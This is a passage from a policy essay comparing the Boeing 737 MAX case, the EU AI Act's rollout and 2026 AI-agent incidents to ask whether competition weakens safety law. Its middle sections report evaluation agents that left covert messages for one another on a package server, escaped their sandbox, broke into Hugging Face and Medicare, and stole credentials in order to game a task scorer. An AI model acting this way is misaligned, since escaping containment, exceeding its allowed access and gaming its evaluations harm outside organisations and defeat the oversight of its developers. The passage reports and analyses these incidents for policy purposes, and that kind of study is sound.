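Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the crashes. In January 2019 it still maintained that it had been right to leave MCAS out of the training material, and it proposed that pilots should only have to read about the revised software. On 10 March a faulty sensor again triggered MCAS, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

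China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. The FAA told Fox Business that it had completed a second risk analysis on 12 March and that its staff had worked overnight on satellite data that might link the accidents (*Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*). The FAA already knew that the first crash involved a dangerous fault which Boeing had not yet fixed, so it had less reason to wait for evidence than a regulator normally does.

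| Event | Date | Time since the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| First known warning inside Boeing | November 2012 | About six years earlier |
| FAA certification | 8 March 2017 | Almost 20 months earlier |
| First crash | 29 October 2018 | – |
| FAA risk estimate | December 2018 | About six weeks |
| Second crash | 10 March 2019 | 132 days |
| FAA grounding | 13 March 2019 | 135 days |
| FAA permission to fly again | 18 November 2020 | Almost 25 months |
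| Reform act becomes law | 27 December 2020 | Almost 26 months |

The delay in grounding the MAX did more harm than Congress's delay in legislating. Grounding the plane immediately after the first crash would have prevented the second, and the FAA needed no new law to do it. By the time Congress was working on legislation, the grounding was keeping passengers off the MAX. During the grounding, Boeing connected MCAS to both sensors and stopped it from activating repeatedly. It also dropped its opposition to simulator training in January 2020.

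Congress tried to make the FAA less dependent on what Boeing chose to tell it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act still let the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees, but it gave the agency more control over those employees and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

### The criminal case

In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading the FAA about MCAS. The department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid a settlement and improved its compliance with anti-fraud laws. In January 2024, two days before that agreement was due to expire, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Prosecutors decided in May that Boeing had breached the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal.

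Under President Trump, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea in May 2025. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists the terms of the new deal: a $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for victims' families and $455 million for Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programmes. In November 2025, O'Connor dismissed the charge because he thought he had no authority to refuse, although he said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public".

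On 31 March 2026, an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the criminal case against Boeing. Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit the company (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). Boeing's lawyer said the company deeply regretted the crashes and that more than 60 families supported the deal. Paul Cassell, who represents other families, complains that the same court called their challenge premature in 2023 and now considers it too late (The Volokh Conspiracy, *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, 2026). The court also refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

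More than seven years after the first crash, Boeing has paid large sums but has not been convicted of misleading the regulator. A company considering whether to hide a problem from the FAA would probably fear these legal consequences less than the commercial ones. By January 2020 Boeing estimated that the crashes would cost it nearly $19 billion, almost 50 times the largest possible discount to Southwest. Even the risk of such a loss had not made Boeing careful enough, perhaps because its managers never thought a crash was likely.

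### How much of this was rivalry?

Competition with Airbus explains Boeing's decision to put new engines on the 737 and much of the hurry that followed. It also made Boeing's promises about pilot training more valuable, since an airline that disliked its terms could buy an A320neo. But Boeing had the money to be careful. The economist William Lazonick calculated that it spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends between 2013 and 2019. He and many former employees blame a culture that put shareholders ahead of engineering, which they trace to Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas.

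The two explanations are compatible, because a rival and investors can both press a company to save money. But the explanations suggest different remedies. Less competition from Airbus might have given Boeing more time, but it would not have stopped managers from spending the savings on shareholders. A better-informed regulator could have required a safer design whether the pressure came from Airbus or from investors.

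The case supports premise 4, that rivalry weakens the law, in a way that the legislative version of the argument does not cover. Boeing withheld information from a regulator that was already in place, partly to protect a selling point against Airbus, and did not need to defeat a bill or delay a rule. However, the FAA had delegated certification work to manufacturers long before the A320neo, so rivalry gave Boeing a reason to exploit this weakness but did not create it.

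### Aviation's long-run safety record

Flying became much safer under the same system, which is the strongest evidence against drawing a general lesson from the MAX. The FAA (2019) told Congress that the risk of a fatal commercial accident in the United States had fallen by 94% since 1997, and that one airline passenger had died in more than 90 million flights over the previous ten years. Throughout this period, Boeing and Airbus competed fiercely and the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees.

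The FAA's figures leave out both MAX crashes because they happened abroad. Better pilot training and air traffic control may also explain some of the improvement. But the previous generation of the 737 had a good record worldwide, with one fatal crash for every 10 million flights. The MAX had about two for every million when regulators grounded it, according to industry estimates in ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. That is about 20 times the earlier rate, though two crashes are too few to give a precise figure.

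Aircraft can be safe despite competition and delegation. This arrangement worked well enough when engineers were improving systems that the FAA understood, but it failed when Boeing added one that the FAA did not understand. Aviation also has a long tradition of investigating accidents and correcting their causes, which helped make the MAX safer after 2019. Regulators can rely on this only when an accident is limited enough for everyone else to learn from it.

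## The EU AI Act: from proposal to enforcement, 2021 to 2026

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce it against developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Several generations of models appeared in the meantime. Unlike the FAA, which already had the power to ground the 737 MAX when the first one crashed, the EU had no such power over AI models when the Commission proposed the Act.

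| Stage | Date | Time since previous stage | Some models announced in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | – | – |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 19 months | Codex, PaLM |
| Negotiators reach agreement | 9 December 2023 | 12 months | GPT-4, Claude 2, Gemini 1.0 |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 8 months | Claude 3, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 |
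| Duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 12 months | o1, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 4 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 12 months | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Mythos |

The AI Act took 63 months to go from proposal to enforcement. Negotiators needed about half of that time to agree on it. After this political agreement, the rest went on formal votes, a detailed code of practice, recruiting staff and giving companies time to prepare before the Commission could enforce the Act. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every three to four months, as METR and others have found, it grew between 64 and 256 times in the two years from the Act's entry into force to its enforcement.

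The AI Act's history is good evidence that law passes through slow stages (premise 3). Most of the delay after December 2023 was built into the timetable, so it is weak evidence about whether rivalry slows the law.

### How general-purpose models got into the Act

The 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use. Software that ranked job applicants or scored people for credit would count as "high-risk" and face strict requirements. The proposal barely addressed general-purpose models, which have no single use. Member states had begun to discuss the problem before ChatGPT came out, but ChatGPT made it urgent, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models.

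France, Germany and Italy objected that November, a few weeks before the negotiations ended. In a joint paper, they proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, and that the law regulate only applications. Mistral, a Paris company founded earlier that year, was campaigning for the same approach, and its advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Supporters of the proposal feared that compliance costs would fall hardest on European companies trying to catch up with American ones.

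This is the clearest example so far of premise 4, that rivalry weakens the law. Three governments opposed binding safety rules largely because they wanted their own companies to compete. They lost the main argument, because the December agreement kept binding duties for every developer of general-purpose models and added heavier ones for the largest models. The Commission thought only GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini were large enough for the heavier duties, so Mistral escaped them at first. The three governments also got a code of practice, but the law behind it is binding.

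In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. This was awkward for anyone who had defended the company as Europe's independent alternative to the American developers.

### What developers of the largest models must do

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers). Ten thousand advanced chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach the threshold in about a month. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, since better methods let developers get the same abilities from less computation. But the Commission can change the threshold or classify a model below it as a systemic risk without a new law, flexibility that the Delaney Clause on food additives lacked.

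All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI. These developers must evaluate their models, protect them from theft and tampering, and report serious incidents. They must also tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model.

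The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025. Companies don't have to sign it, but those that do can use it to show they are obeying the law. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to set out in advance how they will judge and limit risks, and in most cases to let outside experts test their models. The chapter also sets deadlines for the first report of an incident, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

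*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that refuses must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does.

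### A year of duties without penalties

From August 2025 to August 2026, developers had legal duties that the Commission could not enforce. Before this gap began, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission would rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists. But the 60-member panel had only recently held its first meeting when the gap ended, so it can't have raised many alerts.

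The European Commission mainly used what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its AI Office discussed safety practices with developers. It describes these dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and said they would continue after August 2026. This approach probably helped companies that wanted to comply, but it gave the AI Office little leverage over companies that didn't.

In July 2026, a few weeks before the enforcement powers took effect, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence". The rules already applied, but the regulator could not yet enforce them because legislators had chosen to delay its powers.

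The Commission might not have prevented the break-in even if it had been able to issue fines a year earlier, because it had few people to check what companies told it. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* summarises a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

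### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, also asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules made it harder for Europe to compete. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had made a similar case against the EU's digital rules in a 2024 report on competitiveness.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, at first said she opposed a delay but stressed that technical standards had to be ready, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Lawfare's account links the proposal to whether those standards were ready. Rivalry clearly helped the case for postponement, but companies would also have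 had to comply before they knew exactly what to do.

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. It delayed the deadline for uses such as hiring and credit scoring by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved back a year to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* says that the Omnibus mainly changed the dates and left the core requirements as they were.

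The postponed rules protect individuals from bad or unfair decisions. People could face such decisions for 16 more months before the Act protects them, although other laws on discrimination and product safety still apply. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on developers of the most advanced models, so it is weak evidence that competition defeated the rules aimed at mass-casualty harm.

The same package also tightened one part of the Act fairly quickly. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X under a different law, after sexually explicit images made with its Grok tool appeared there (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Omnibus then banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026,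 about 11 months after the investigation opened.

William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a general image tool can also fall under the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Breaches can cost a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The harm was well under way before the ban, so the law came too late for the people in those images. But the ban took only 11 months, compared with five years for the rest of the Act, which shows that adding a new rule to an existing law can be convenient.

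### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information, test models itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, gives the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can also restrict the sale of a model or have the model withdrawn from the European market. In a short race like the one Han and colleagues model, this may deter a developer more than a fine, because the developer could lose the prize for winning.

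The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal dialogues. On this account, the often quoted figure of 30 companies is for requests about copyright and training data, not safety.

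The recipients of the requests for information included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, as Virkkunen confirmed in an interview reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The requests contained no accusation of lawbreaking. Mondaq calls them legally binding, although Mätzler says they were titled "Simple request for information".

Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in November that all the companies sent the safety questions had answered them, and that the AI Office was still analysing their replies (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*). On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them, what had happened in Europe and how the companies had changed their practices.

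Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had reported in October that the EU was investigating the two companies. But Virkkunen's account in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) suggests that the Commission had not yet formally opened an investigation. She said that requests for information always come first and that an investigation was also possible.

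By early December the Commission had announced no fine or order against a developer of general-purpose models. Four months is short for such a case, so this doesn't show that the Commission is unwilling to act. Campaigners are still impatient. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had called for early use of the enforcement powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. An open letter described by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, asked European leaders to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removing models from the market. It also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The FAA had the same problem when it relied on Boeing to explain MCAS.

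Foreign governments may also discourage enforcement. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Any large fine under the AI Act would probably fall on an American company too. International rivalry could weaken a law after its adoption through such threats, though nobody has shown that this one has changed a decision about AI.

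### Whether the Act covers tests

The incidents of summer 2026 exposed a harder legal problem than the lack of fines. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers think this exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach.

A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. No court has decided whether this interpretation is right.

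Even if the official is right, the Act would apply only after a developer had failed to contain its model. The Commission could then punish the developer but might struggle to require better containment beforehand, which is a plausible reason to call the rule too weak as well as too late. The gap may be smaller in practice, because developers must protect the models they already sell and tell the Commission about advanced ones in development. In its first requests, the AI Office asked developers whether they run their models in environments the models can't break out of, so it evidently believes it can at least request this information.

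Legislators wrote the exemption mainly to protect ordinary research, and they expected harm to come from products. Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same assumption, which fits hiring software better than AI agents.

### Have companies changed what they do?

The main defence of the Act is that it changed companies' behaviour before it led to any fines, but the most visible changes are hard to attribute to it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first safety frameworks between September 2023 and May 2024, before the Act entered into force. The companies may have expected regulation, but they also had other reasons to publish, including pressure from their own staff and from governments outside Europe.

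Delayed releases are not much better evidence. Google delayed its Bard chatbot in the EU in 2023, and Meta delayed its AI assistant there in 2024. In both cases the Irish data-protection regulator had raised privacy concerns, which fall under an older law, the GDPR. Both products remained available elsewhere. There is no clear case of a developer delaying a frontier model worldwide because of the AI Act.

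Incident reporting is the most convincing change. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before telling the public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission could not yet fine them at the time. Without a legal duty to report and an office to report to, the Commission could easily have learned of every incident from the news. It did learn of some that way, as Virkkunen admitted in November, partly because companies don't always know what their own agents are doing and can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

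Virkkunen believes that rivalry lowers safety effort. She told reporters in Dublin in October that companies "are not investing enough time and resources" in testing their models because global competition is so hard (The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*). This is a regulator's opinion, and the break-ins she was responding to are imperfect evidence for it, since they occurred during tests. At the same conference, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for mandatory incident reporting, which the Act already requires of developers of the most advanced models. OpenAI's finance chief asked for a balance between safety and speed. Competing companies do not all oppose safety rules, although they may disagree about how strict the rules should be.

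The critics have the better case on damage to outside organisations. The Act could not yet be enforced when the break-ins began, and it may still not cover tests properly. Their argument about the Omnibus is weaker, because the Omnibus postponed different duties. The Act has come in time to be tested on mass-casualty harm, and its value there will depend on whether the AI Office can check what developers tell it.

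The Act also has an advantage over the test-ban treaty of 1963, which China did not join, because a Chinese developer that sells its models in Europe must obey the same rules as an American one. This weakens the objection that regulation only holds back the companies that accept it. A developer can avoid the rules by leaving the European market, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in May 2023 that his company might do so if it couldn't comply. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI later signed the Code.

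## The AI-agent intrusions of 2026 and how fast institutions responded

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, the European Commission would not be able to enforce its rules on frontier models for another three weeks. California already had a law in force, but the state said the break-in did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. A bill reached Congress within 12 days and was still in committee in late November.

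### What the agents did

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by itself using software tools. OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit a weakness in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access, but could fetch software packages from an internal server. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company ran these tests without the safeguards used in its commercial products, to measure the models' full abilities.

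The agents found a way to leave one another messages on the package server, and then a way to reach the internet through it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. Roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, a figure that OpenAI accepted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, accounted for about 5%, according to an estimate in a summary by Greenblatt (2026).

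Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They copied four private code repositories and some private data, and collected passwords for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also stored material in a stranger's account at a second company, and broke into an application that a customer was running at a third, the cloud provider Modal. Modal said its platform was unharmed.

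The losses OpenAI reported were copied data and stolen credentials. An agent also modified a private copy of Hugging Face's source code, but the change never reached a product, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

The agents were trying to get a passing score. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from this group. Within hours, the agents found a way to generate the right answers without solving the tasks. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they got the answers, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that most agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. The attack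 gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they got the answers.

### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this behaviour before. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server to communicate. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

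On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had crashed the server, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, closed the route they knew about and rebuilt the server. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way onto the internet.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) blames poor escalation for some of this. The leaders who handled the July incident did not realize that agents had been communicating with one another, although colleagues had seen this in May and June. OpenAI concedes that it should have acted sooner on some early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

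Nearly everything known about these warnings comes from OpenAI. The outside investigators spent six days at the company and looked almost entirely at what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Their remit did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment, but they say they knew a report like theirs might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their editing. They stand by their conclusions, but those are about the agents, so the account of management failures has not been independently checked.

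### The response, counted in days

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 0 |
| Hugging Face discloses a security incident | 16 July | 5 |
| OpenAI connects the incident to its own agents | 20 July | 9 |
| OpenAI tells the public | 21 July | 10 |
| Two House members introduce the first bill | 23 July | 12 |
| OpenAI announces a pause in some training | 18 August | 38 |
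| OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish their findings | 26 August | 46 |
| Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry | by 11 September | no more than 62 |
| European Commission sends questions about the incidents | 6 November | 118 |

The response moved quickly in the first ten days largely because the victim was a technology company that noticed the intrusion and disclosed it. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems set off an alert. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the earlier intrusion. Without the second intrusion and Hugging Face's openness, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what its agents had done.

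Legislators were also quick to introduce a bill. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a frontier system to slow down or shut down, was in committee on day 138, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission's probe of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers does not belong in the table. Axios reported that it was already under way before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. The probe could be mistaken for a response because an official confirmed it on 30 September, 81 days after the attack.

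On 4 September, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, the legislators who wrote the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, asked AI companies to negotiate a safety pact among themselves. They did so because technical progress was "likely to exceed the current speed of government action", as quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Legislators have good reason to defend legislation, so their statement is better evidence for premise 3, that law moves through slow stages, than the same statement from a company would be.

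The attack spread through a company's systems in 13 hours, too fast for any government to intervene, whatever laws it had passed. A law could only have helped by requiring OpenAI to contain its agents properly beforehand, or by getting the warnings of May and June to somebody who would act on them.

### Medicare and the other intrusions

The response was slower in Australia. On 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents gained access to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October, 110 days after the access.

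| | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| From the intrusion to OpenAI's discovery | 9 days | 44 to 74 days |
| From discovery to telling the victim | same day | 10 to 40 days |
| From the intrusion to the first legislative step | 12 days (a bill) | 110 days (a hearing) |

The ranges for Medicare allow for any discovery date in August. Even on the earliest date, more than half of the 84 days had passed before OpenAI discovered the access. Parliament then held its hearing within four weeks of the government learning about it, which is quick for a legislature. The long delay was at OpenAI, which was slow to notice the access and then to report it.

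Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents. Anthropic said on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured evaluations going back to April, so the public learned of the earliest break-in about three months or more after it happened. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* mentions these break-ins alongside OpenAI's.

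### Which laws already applied

California's SB 53 seems at first like a good fit. It requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert the authorities within 24 hours if a life is at imminent risk, according to the text in Counsel Stack, a legal database. The law also extends beyond products on sale, since its definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes risks from developing and storing a model as well as from deploying it.

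But that definition covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that, in the state's view, the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's broader 2024 bill instead of vetoing it.

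SB 53's rule demands too little here, which is especially damaging given the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks so that later policy can be better. On that description, the state would want to hear about a break-in by hundreds of agents even if nobody was hurt. A threshold high enough to exclude it leaves officials to learn about the early, survivable incidents from the news.

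The EU AI Act's exemption for testing may cover the whole episode, although OpenAI did report the break-in to the European Commission, which could not yet fine the company. The Act may therefore not apply to development, which California's law covers, but it sets a lower threshold for harm than California's very high one. The AI Kill Switch Act could also miss such a case, because its definition of an incident excludes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and other structured tests.

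Laws against computer misuse are older and broader. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and the agents plainly had none. Some of them noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. But an agent can't stand trial, and OpenAI maintains that no person directed or intended the break-in. A prosecutor would probably have to show that someone did. A claim that the company was careless fits more naturally in a civil suit.

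By early December, as far as is publicly known, nobody had enforced any of these laws over the intrusions. California had required no report, the Commission was still asking questions, and prosecutors had announced no charges. By the five dates, the harm came after the laws began to apply but before they were first enforced. The rules either required too little or did not yet have a regulator to enforce them.

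In August, OpenAI responded by asking California for a stricter rule, which would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It had opposed Californian legislation in 2024, as Engadget points out. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also connects the request to the attack. OpenAI had the worst incident of the summer, and the duty it asked for would bind its rivals as well. This is what the simpler race models predict, and it is the opposite of premise 4, that rivalry weakens the law.

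A rough calculation suggests that such a rule could have mattered. Suppose a reporting duty had covered training runs, with SB 53's 15-day deadline counted from 26 May, when agents reached the internet. The report would have been due on 10 June, eight days before the Medicare access and a month before the attack on Hugging Face. This generously assumes both that OpenAI would have recognised the episode as reportable, although its own leaders missed the significance of the messages weeks later, and that California officials would have known what to do with the report.

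### Did competition cause the failures?

The published reports document three kinds of mistake:

- **Test design.** OpenAI gave agents tasks that may have had no solution, let some of them work on these for an extremely long time, and used a model that it had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. During training, agents had sometimes earned rewards for cheating, which reinforced the habit.
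- **Containment.** The sandboxes depended on a shared server that itself had access to the internet. Agents found unknown flaws in it, and then found more after OpenAI had fixed the first ones.
- **Monitoring.** OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

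OpenAI says that it applied its strongest protections to products but had not extended them to all internal tests, and that several unlikely conditions came together. The first explanation is believable, and it also describes a choice about where to spend effort. The second is harder to accept because Anthropic had three break-ins during its own evaluations in the same few months.

The claim that rivalry drove these choices is an inference, which the EU's Henna Virkkunen made when she blamed global competition for inadequate testing. The most suggestive evidence for it is the restart on 7 July, two days after responders had found that agents controlled a server. A company in less of a hurry might have waited until it understood how that had happened. OpenAI also says the controls it has added since then came at significant cost and delayed its frontier research, so precautions evidently slow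 a developer down, as they do in most race models.

However, neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a rival or a launch date as a reason for any of the decisions, and the model that did most of the damage was not being prepared for release. The evaluation that went wrong was itself a safety precaution. A developer that cared only about speed could have skipped it, and these agents would then have had no ExploitGym scorer to cheat. The race models treat safety as a single quantity that a company chooses more or less of, which does not describe very well a company that runs a careful test in an environment it has not properly secured.

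In the Boeing case, minutes from 2013 show employees giving cost and training as reasons for playing down the MCAS software. OpenAI has published nothing comparable, but a company is unlikely to volunteer such minutes, and Boeing's came out only because a congressional committee demanded documents. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early warnings. Ignorance and poor communication explain the failures at least as well as competition does, unless that review or the Senate inquiry produces internal messages about deadlines.

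### Harm before release

These intrusions reached the middle grade of serious harm, which is damage to outside organisations or infrastructure. No deaths or injuries have been reported, and the intrusions were far below the mass-casualty grade that SB 53 addresses. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the safety group Encode AI, told KQED that AI will try to break out of its sandbox in certain circumstances, and that this was the first very big example.

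The intrusions show a gap in rules that take effect only when a company releases a product. Customers never had access to the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so requiring a licence to sell it, or banning its sale, would not have prevented the attack.

A rule that covered only evaluations might also come too late. On 26 May, about six weeks before the July attack, agents in a separate research run acted without permission on Hugging Face, using login tokens that other people had accidentally exposed to create a repository and set up a relay to the internet there. OpenAI has found no evidence linking the two incidents. The first of the messages that preceded the July attack came from a training run, while the model was still being made.

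## Developers' pledges to pause and what competition did to them

In September 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, several months before the agent intrusions, and gave competition as a reason. Later that year Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work, but only for days or weeks, and mostly after something had gone wrong.

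The pledges test premise 1, that rivalry lowers safety effort, more directly than the intrusions did. OpenAI doesn't mention a rival in its accounts of the Hugging Face attack, whereas both companies explain in their safety policies how a competitor's behaviour could change their own.

### Anthropic's promise and its replacement

The original version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, matched levels of capability with levels of safeguards. Anthropic said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this a public commitment. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and it had warned that it might if other developers made no similar promise, but many people had understood the promise as binding.

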